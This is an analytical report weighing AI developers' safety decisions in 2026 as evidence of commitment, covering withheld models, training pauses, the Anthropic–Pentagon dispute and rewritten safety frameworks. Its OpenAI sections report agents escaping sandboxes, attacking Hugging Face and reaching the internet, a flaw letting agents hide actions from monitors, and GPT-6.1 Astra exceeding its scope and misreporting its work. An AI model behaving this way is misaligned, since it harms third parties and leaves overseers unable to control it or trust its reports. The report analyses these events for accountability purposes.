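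A shortage of computing power explains a small launch better than it explains a refusal to sell. An opportunistic company short of computing power would normally charge a high price for a very desirable model and sell to whoever could pay. Anthropic instead chose its customers by whether they could repair software, and offered them $100 million in free usage.

Marcus complains that Anthropic then "tacked some guardrails on" and began selling the model it had called too dangerous. But an if-then commitment prescribes releasing a model once safeguards are ready, so the sale counts against the earlier hold only if the safeguards were poor. They may have been, since Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, which accepts that the cautious roll-out was justified, says that people apparently got around them shortly after release. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group also gained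 access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, while the model was still being withheld.

The safeguards cost Anthropic some sales. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the company's biological restrictions are, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against it.

### Whether the danger was an advertisement

Big Technology asked in April whether "most dangerous" had become a new way of saying "most powerful", and Marcus thinks Anthropic played the media. If this suspicion is right, withholding a model attracts customers who believe the model is strong and don't care whether its maker is careful. Like the other gains that don't depend on trust, this lowers the net cost of withholding.

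How much a developer gains from withholding a model matters more than whether it gains at all. Releasing a model that leads on 17 of 18 benchmarks also gets attention, so the relevant gain is only the extra attention from withholding it. OpenAI had no sales to lose by delaying GPT-2, so any extra attention was enough to make up for the delay. For Mythos, the extra attention would have had to be worth about $1.6 billion on the middle assumption. The two announcements sounded alike, as Marcus says, but the second was far more expensive to copy.

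Tech Trenches bases its version of the argument on timing. Its author lists Amodei's and Anthropic's warnings of danger since 2019 and finds that every one in 2026 came close to a product launch or financing event. He says he cannot prove that anyone timed them and doesn't think he needs to. But he needs more evidence than these dates, because Anthropic had a launch or financing event about once a month in the second half of 2026. At that rate, a warning on a random date would fall within ten days of one about two times in three.

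The approaching share sale is a more serious problem for Anthropic's defenders than press coverage is. The company filed confidentially for its listing at the start of June, days before Fable 5 came out. A loss of $1.6 billion is about 0.1% of the value at which it later went public. An opportunistic company planning to list could have accepted that loss if it expected a reputation for both power and caution to raise its value by at least that percentage. The Mythos decision is therefore far from proof that Anthropic is trustworthy, although few other developers have given up as much.

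### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In mid-July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

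This case has the clearest earlier promise. A Futurism article, reposted by lamplighter in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (2026), interprets the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development at this level of risk. Altman made a similar point on X, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities were outstripping safety. But OpenAI was also preparing another version of the framework, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The same week, OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had dissolved the team responsible for evaluating such risks, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

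OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that experts put the cost of the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million, and that work on customer-facing products had continued. For a company with Anthropic's sales, a two-week launch delay would cost about $0.5 billion on the middle assumption. OpenAI may have lost much less, since it launched GPT-6 Astra in early September.

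Altman defended the pause by stressing that OpenAI had acted alone, although he wanted the whole industry to agree on standards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the pause with Meta's acceleration. On this view, the pause put OpenAI at a disadvantage to its rivals.

The circumstances weaken his argument. OpenAI's own agents had just attacked another company, and an opportunist would also stop a process that could produce a second attack and a lawsuit. More than 1,000 technology workers had signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, so OpenAI might have lost staff by continuing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. OpenAI could also use the episode politically. In its policy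 newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, it asked California to require monitoring during training and stronger cybersecurity. Such a law would make rivals bear costs that OpenAI had already accepted.

The second pause followed another breach in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

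OpenAI used those days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. The results suggest that the pause was more than publicity, but also that any company would have needed it. A developer whose agents can reach the internet unnoticed risks losing control of its computers and the models on them. The repairs therefore offset some of what a developer loses by pausing, perhaps all of it.

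The findings also raise doubts about whether 11 days was enough. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI alone decided when it had met its condition for resuming. Outsiders can give OpenAI some credit for stopping twice, but an opportunistic developer would probably have stopped both times too.

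### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while that second pause was still in force, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. Jain gave no figure for that bar, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was following a rule or making a judgement.

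The Journal called the decision a rare case of a major AI company cancelling a release over safety, and there is a good argument that OpenAI gave up something valuable. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, which is what buyers of AI agents want. Jain said it was also less prone to "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. A developer that cared only about sales might have released it with a warning.

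OpenAI's next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The decision therefore left a gap of two to seven weeks, depending on when in October the launch would have been. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, so an improved version might have added 5% to sales. At Anthropic's rate of sales, that comes to $0.2–0.4 billion.

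Jain's explanation also supports the opposite reading. She said OpenAI had to choose between a model that stays within its instructions and one that keeps working when it meets an obstacle. A model that goes beyond its instructions is a worse product. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was not always honest with users about its actions. A business that gives such an agent access to its accounts has to check everything the agent does, which removes much of the reason for buying it.

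Other circumstances meant that OpenAI gave up less by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and the Sol and Luna models the week before, so its customers had plenty of new models to choose from. A cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, went on sale soon afterwards. Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. With its agents' intrusions already in the news, OpenAI had good reason not to launch a model that tended to exceed its authority.

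The two faults that Jain named harm different people. If a model misreports its work, it harms the buyer, who finds out and stops paying, so even an opportunistic developer would want to fix that. A model that goes beyond its authorised scope may harm a third party, as it did Hugging Face, and the buyer may never notice. Withholding a model for the second fault is therefore better evidence of commitment. OpenAI cited both faults and did not say whether either alone would have been enough for it to withhold the model.

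Suppose a committed developer would have shelved this model 90% of the time and an opportunist 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an outsider who started at even odds would now think OpenAI 60% likely to be committed. Test results for GPT-6.2 Astra could justify a larger update. If the model stays within scope more reliably than GPT-6.1 Astra but gives up on more tasks, OpenAI accepted a less capable product for the sake of people who aren't its customers. If it does better on both, OpenAI may have delayed the release only to finish the product.

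### Meta's Muse model

Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse family over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown. His is the best available argument for counting the delay in Meta's favour: a company that holds back its own model without a law or a pact with rivals has shown that it can restrain itself.

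The same argument gave him a reason to tell the story, because a record of self-restraint helps Meta oppose rules that would bind it. Meta may also have had less to lose from a delay than the leading developers. Muse Spark, the first model in the family, came fourth on one widely used index in April, according to R&D World, and a company in that position may want extra time to improve a model anyway. To estimate what Meta lost by waiting, an outsider would need to know when it had planned to launch the delayed model and how that model compared with those already on sale. It is also unclear whether Meta's safety framework required the delay. Until Meta supplies those details, the claim is weak evidence of its trustworthiness.

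### How expensive each decision would have been to copy

The table ranks the cases by how much an opportunist in the same position would have expected to give up, after accounting for its business reasons to do the same thing. The dollar figures are rough estimates of lost revenue and don't account for those reasons. The order of the second and third cases is uncertain because nobody outside Anthropic knows what it expected Claude to earn in 2022.

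| Rank | Case | Earlier promise | What the developer gave up | Business reasons to do the same | Weight as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | None evident | $0.4 billion to $3.6 billion in sales, and part of a commercial lead | Legal risk, scarce computing power, publicity before a share sale | Moderate |
| 2 | First Claude, 2022–23 | None | Very large in hindsight, perhaps little expected at the time | Safety-minded investors, an unfinished product | Moderate |
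| 3 | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | A standard with no published figure | $0.2 billion to $0.4 billion in sales | A worse product, legal risk, a full product range | Weak to moderate |
| 4 | OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Yes, at least for August | Two weeks and 11 days of some training, with little visible effect on launches | Security repairs, legal risk, pressure from staff | Weak |
| 5 | GPT-2, 2019 | None | Almost nothing | Publicity | Very weak |
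| Unranked | Meta's Muse model, 2026 | Unclear | Unknown | A weaker model, a political argument against regulation | Very weak |

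## Refused customers and contracts

The cost of withholding a model depends on when the developer would otherwise have released it, and outsiders can only guess at that date. A refused contract leaves a better record because it has a stated value and the customer can also say what it wanted. The best-documented case is Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over two limits on the military use of Claude.

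### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling that sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude or switch the model off.

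In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

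On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would cut it off from the Pentagon, Pentagon contractors and other agencies, and declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Two days later Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms.

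Anthropic therefore knew the likely penalty before it refused, whereas in 2022 it could not have known how much it would lose by holding back the first Claude. An opportunist in its position would have taken Hegseth's threat into account.

### The penalties and the court rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

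In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before calling it a danger. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

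The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge to the second designation, declined in April to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs in wartime. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority required only a reasonable fear that Claude might fail during an operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

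On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, but the surviving designation keeps it out of Pentagon supply chains. Contractors that use Claude in government work face legal risk until Anthropic wins, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

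### How other developers answered

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. According to press reports that week, xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it too had ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Its published wording tied these limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, it added more explicit language on surveillance, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he had just lost the customer to OpenAI.

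A developer gives up almost nothing by promising not to do what the law already forbids, so OpenAI's limits are weak evidence of commitment. An opportunistic developer in Anthropic's place could have accepted similar wording, kept the contract and told the public that its principles were intact. Anthropic rejected "all lawful uses" even though the penalty for refusing was explicit.

Accepting the Pentagon's terms doesn't show that a developer is opportunistic, because a company can care about dangerous models and still believe elected governments should decide how to use weapons. The penalty also makes acceptance less informative. In the model, no developer keeps a promise once its cost exceeds R + b, and a credible threat of blacklisting could raise the cost above that level. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that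 seventeen former officials made a related argument to the appeals court, writing that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

### What the refusal cost

The contract was small. Spread evenly over two years, $200 million is $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, including about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, so the contract was worth at most about 0.5% of sales when Anthropic refused. It is also uncertain whether Anthropic lost this revenue. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers told Judge Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended, which she attributed to her injunction.

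The threatened penalties were much larger, but most of the published figures come from parties with a reason to shade them.

| Effect | Published figure | Who supplied it, and why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lost Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | Court record; a ceiling, not a payment |
| Lost revenue if every ban took full effect | "Multiple billions" in 2026, including 50–100% of defence-related revenue | Anthropic, which had to persuade a judge that it faced serious harm |
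| Worried business customers | More than 100 inquiries | Anthropic; an inquiry isn't a cancellation |
| Pentagon work moved to other suppliers | At least two-thirds of AI workflows by June | The Pentagon, which wanted to show it could manage without Claude |

Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The California court record supports a narrower claim, since its "multiple billions" is a forecast of what Anthropic would lose without the injunction. In the clearest example of a loss in that record, a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

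The strength of the signal depends on the loss Anthropic could expect on 26 February. Suppose it put the full damage at $3 billion, and saw a 50% chance that Hegseth would carry out his threat and a 50% chance of stopping him in court if he did. The expected damage was then $0.75 billion. Adding the contract brings the total to a little under $1 billion, or about 5% of a year's sales at the first-quarter rate. The probabilities are guesses, but the expected loss would stay well above the value of the contract unless Anthropic had been almost sure that Hegseth was bluffing.

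Judge Lin's ruling complicates the estimate of Anthropic's loss. She concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its public statements and would plausibly have made a quiet deal with it afterwards. If she is right, Anthropic might have lost only the contract by refusing in private, and much of the larger loss came from speaking out. But speaking out also let customers and staff see the refusal. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim, so it isn't settled whether the refusal or the public statements caused the loss.

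Some political consequences are even harder to attribute. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington in June to argue against an export control on its models. The Commerce Department lifted restrictions on two of the models at the end of the month, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. Officials may have been quicker to restrict a company that had defied them, but a model with Mythos's hacking abilities would have worried them anyway. Parts of the government also remained willing to deal with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed working with it on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

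### What Anthropic gained, and what it told investors

The refusal also brought in customers. The day after the ban, Claude reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States, and Anthropic said in early March that its paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. It didn't say how many had joined because of the dispute. At $20 a month, the price of the basic paid plan, about 420,000 new subscribers would have to stay for a year to replace a year's revenue from the Pentagon agreement. Replacing $3 billion would take 12.5 million subscribers, so the consumer response could easily have made up for losing the contract, but probably not for the threatened ban.

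Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and the refusal gave them more reason for fear than admiration, since a company that also sells to the military could lose contracts by using Claude. But the refusal evidently appealed to people Anthropic might want to hire, because thirty-eight employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side in their personal capacities. Anthropic's own researchers might also have resigned if it had given in. The risk of resignations would give an opportunistic developer with the same workforce a reason to refuse too.

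In the prospectus published on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra contractual protection. Newsbeast lists further risks that Anthropic linked to its public positions, including investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions affecting its staff. The warnings show that, eight months after the refusal, Anthropic still expected its positions to be costly, and it went to the stock market without abandoning the two limits. They don't measure actual losses, because companies write such sections partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

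The refusal would probably have been harder for an opportunist to copy than any of the withheld releases. The expected loss was of the same order as the cost of holding back Mythos, but no technical danger would have forced a careless company to make the same choice. The main doubt is that negotiations continued until at least 4 March, and outsiders don't know how far Anthropic was prepared to move in the drafts.

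### Chinese-controlled companies and strict safeguards

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling Claude to companies more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever those companies operate. An executive told the Financial Times that this would reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In his February statement on the Pentagon, Amodei put the loss at "several hundred million dollars". Neither of them said what period the figure covered or listed the lost customers. Anthropic's sales were running at more than $5 billion a year at the time of the change, so a loss of $300 million a year would have been about 6% of sales, or twelve times the Pentagon contract's share.

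Yet an opportunist would have had more reason to make this decision. Rival developers can use a model's answers to train their own, and refusing Chinese-controlled buyers makes that harder. Anthropic had signed its Pentagon agreement only two months earlier, and excluding these buyers could help it win more defence work. It had also been lobbying for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so continuing to sell to Chinese-owned firms would have looked inconsistent. OpenAI had already blocked access from China in July 2024. The ban is therefore moderate evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for national security, and weak evidence about its attitude to dangerous models.

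Customers lost to safeguards are less visible. Anthropic, for example, has not published how many customers it lost to Claude's biology restrictions. thezvi lists data retention problems with Fable, the public version of Mythos, among the reasons Anthropic struggled against its rivals in the third quarter. If Anthropic keeps customers' data to detect misuse, some of that lost business is a cost of safety, although unpopular models were also to blame.

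In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of their questions. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. According to Steptoe, the appeals court still cited Claude's refusal to answer an agency's researchers as support for the Pentagon's fear that Claude might fail in an operation.

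Before giving a developer credit for lost sales, an outsider should check whether its strictness was deliberate or the result of bad engineering. A filter that rejects legitimate scientists by mistake loses the company money but is little evidence of its values, because the company would fix the errors if it could. It would be better evidence if a developer knew how many buyers its filter turned away, had a looser version ready and still kept the strict one. An opportunist would have little reason to keep it, since few outsiders would notice the switch.

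### Refusals by Google and Microsoft

Google made comparable refusals in 2018. It declined to renew its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of employees signed a protest letter. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and in October withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked certifications for parts of the contract. In February 2025 it removed the weapons ban from its principles, so the 2018 refusals were not proof of a lasting commitment, even on weapons.

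In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft kept its other business with the ministry. Its staff had been protesting for months, and a company worried only about its reputation might also have cut off the services.

### Whether a firm that refuses a contract would halt a model

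A developer that holds a limit on military use shows that it will lose money to keep that limit. There is a reasonable case for inferring from this that it would also stop building a model that became dangerous, which many people want to know. The same executives make both decisions, and thezvi reads the prospectus as leaving Anthropic's founders largely in control for as long as enough of them stay. Anthropic's refusal showed that those people could resist a deadline, a hostile government and an easy compromise.

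The prospect of losing staff works in the same direction. If researchers joined because they expected the company to keep its commitments, they would be at least as likely to leave over a dangerous model as over a military contract. The inference is weaker for Google, whose staff played a large part in its 2018 refusal but didn't stop the company from changing its policy later.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon without making a scientific judgement or taking any new action, because it only had to keep terms that had been in force for two years. To halt a model, it would have to conclude from ambiguous tests that the model was too dangerous, and then stop work that everyone in the company had planned to continue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't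 guarantee that it will get them right. A sincere company could refuse the Pentagon and still fail to halt a dangerous model because it had persuaded itself that the evidence was inconclusive.

The refusal also put less at stake than halting a model might. Military sales were a small part of Anthropic's business, whereas thezvi describes its core plan as using AI to build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to rivals if it fails. If the refusal had an expected cost of about $1 billion, an outsider can infer little from it about what Anthropic would do when halting a model might cost $15 billion or $50 billion.

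Anthropic's conduct that week is the most direct evidence that outsiders can't infer from one kept promise that a company will keep its others. On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, it issued a new version of its safety framework without its earlier commitment to pause, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay. The same leaders therefore withdrew one promise at almost the same time as they held firm on another. The company may have seen the two decisions as consistent, because it could refuse a military use on its own, while pausing on its own might let less careful rivals pull ahead.

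The likelihood ratio can express the difference. Suppose a developer that truly values its military limits would have refused the Pentagon 60% of the time, and one that doesn't would have refused 5% of the time. The ratio is 12, and an outsider who began at even odds becomes 92% confident that the developer values the limits. Now suppose that developers that would halt a dangerous model also refuse the Pentagon 60% of the time, but those that wouldn't halt one refuse 30% of the time, because some of them dislike the government's policies or fear losing staff. The ratio falls to 2, and the outsider, again starting at even odds, becomes only 67% confident that the developer would halt. An outsider who thinks that military ethics and fear of dangerous models usually go together should replace the 30% with a lower figure, and one who gives more weight to the withdrawn pause should replace it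 with a higher one.

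## Commitments weakened before they became expensive

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its framework and dropped its commitment to pause before any model had required a pause. This broke no promise, so a tally of kept and broken promises would omit it, even though the commitment was probably the most expensive any developer had made.

### How a clean record can leave out every costly promise

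Suppose a developer makes ten safety promises. It keeps six that require little sacrifice. Three others would require a large sacrifice, but it rewrites them before anything triggers them. The tenth applies only to a model with a dangerous ability that none of its models has shown. The developer can truthfully report that it kept all six promises that came due, although it has never had to give up anything that mattered.

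At the earlier rates of 99% for committed developers and 95% for opportunists, each kept promise has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. If the six promises are independent, their combined ratio is 1.28, which raises an outsider's confidence that a developer is committed from 50% to 56%. An outsider who wrongly assumed that opportunists keep such promises only half the time would calculate a combined ratio of about 60 and become 98% confident.

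The three rewrites are evidence too. Careful companies have honest reasons to revise their rules, so suppose that committed developers rewrite an expensive promise 30% of the time and opportunists 60%. If the developer changed all three promises in one revision, an outsider should count that as a single decision with a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Multiplying by 1.28 gives 0.64, which lowers the outsider's confidence that the developer is committed from 50% to 39%, even though the record looked like six promises kept out of six.

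Rewriting a promise also damages a developer's reputation less than breaking it. In the earlier model, a developer that breaks its promise gets none of the reward of 100. A developer that rewrites its promise gets 40 if outsiders still think it 40% likely to be committed. An opportunist would then rewrite any promise that would cost more than 60 to keep, even if keeping it would have convinced everyone that the developer was committed. A committed developer that values the extra safety at 30 would rewrite any promise that would cost more than 90 to keep.

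A promise that has never been triggered would normally give outsiders no reason to change their opinion of a developer. But the developer usually decides whether a model has reached the trigger. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure, but outsiders who have only the developer's test results can't check that. If a developer did give in, its promise would look to them as if it had never been triggered.

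### What the companies changed

Three developers have rewritten important parts of their frameworks since 2023. The table sets the earlier position beside the later one.

| Developer and subject | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pausing | 2023: the safety levels require it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind | February 2026: it recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
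| Anthropic, theft by insiders | Before May 2025: its security standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised | May 2025: the standard excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those whom a state has compromised |
| OpenAI, dangerous models | December 2023: it will release only models that it rates "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | April 2025: it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
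| Google DeepMind, dangerous models | May 2024: if a model reaches a threshold before safeguards are ready, it will hold further release or development, or add other protocols | February 2025: its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones |

The 2023 wording in the first row comes from PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, describes the old policy as a set of capability levels, each with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable.

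### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic explains the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation were behind the decision.

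The argument is serious, because a committed developer that believed a pause would make the world more dangerous would have good reason to withdraw a promise to pause. But Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to become burdensome and counterproductive, so outsiders never saw whether Anthropic would have kept the promise to its own disadvantage.

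Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate promises that cut into returns. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Many also expect it to make some effort from now on, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

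Part of the dispute is about what Anthropic had led people to believe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one of the company's board members contrasted the new, more flexible system with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", meaning binding itself in advance so that it couldn't give in later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the change accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the company was bound, and had told the critic to hold it to that. If that account is right, Anthropic was rewarded for a binding promise while it remained free to change the text.

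Anthropic's conduct since then counts against the most pessimistic predictions. It held back Mythos in the spring and delayed a training run in November, neither of which the new framework appears to have required. But the delays lasted weeks or a few months, whereas the old commitment had no time limit.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay, both about "highly capable" models. It defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

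- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case of this kind, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

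Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when pausing would cost the most. Suppose a pause costs 40 when rivals are far behind or equally careful, and 110 when a careless one is close. Under an unconditional promise in the earlier model, only committed developers would pause at a cost of 110, so outsiders could identify them. If the promise exempts that case, committed and uncommitted developers both keep it whenever it applies, and an outsider who thought a developer was 50% likely to be committed has no reason to change that estimate.

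The condition about Anthropic's lead is also hard to meet if, as Amodei says, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The capability threshold may be closer to being met. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and about 80% of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches. METR's baseline differs from the one in the framework, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has reached the threshold. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

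### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. It says that before adjusting its requirements, it will confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Its reasoning resembles Anthropic's, since holding back one model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale.

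Google DeepMind argues that one company's precautions benefit society much less if the rest of the field doesn't take them. Its exception is shorter than OpenAI's and doesn't list steps Google must take before relying on it. Outsiders could therefore notice OpenAI using its exception, if OpenAI follows its own procedure, but might not notice Google doing the same.

One company's use of such a clause can also trigger another's. A careless release by one company could give OpenAI grounds to relax a requirement, and OpenAI's release might then give Google a reason to do less. Each company would have acted within its published framework, so none would have a recorded breach.

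OpenAI published its revised framework in April 2025, two months after warning that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed its "high" threshold. In July it treated a model as highly capable in biology for the first time. The old rule would still have allowed that model's release if safeguards had brought the rating down to medium, so the change may have given OpenAI little extra freedom to release it. The clause about rivals matters more for a model whose safeguards aren't good enough.

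### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised, with no exceptions, to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led a new team to do this work. Computing power was scarce, and the same chips could have trained or served products, so keeping the promise would be expensive almost immediately.

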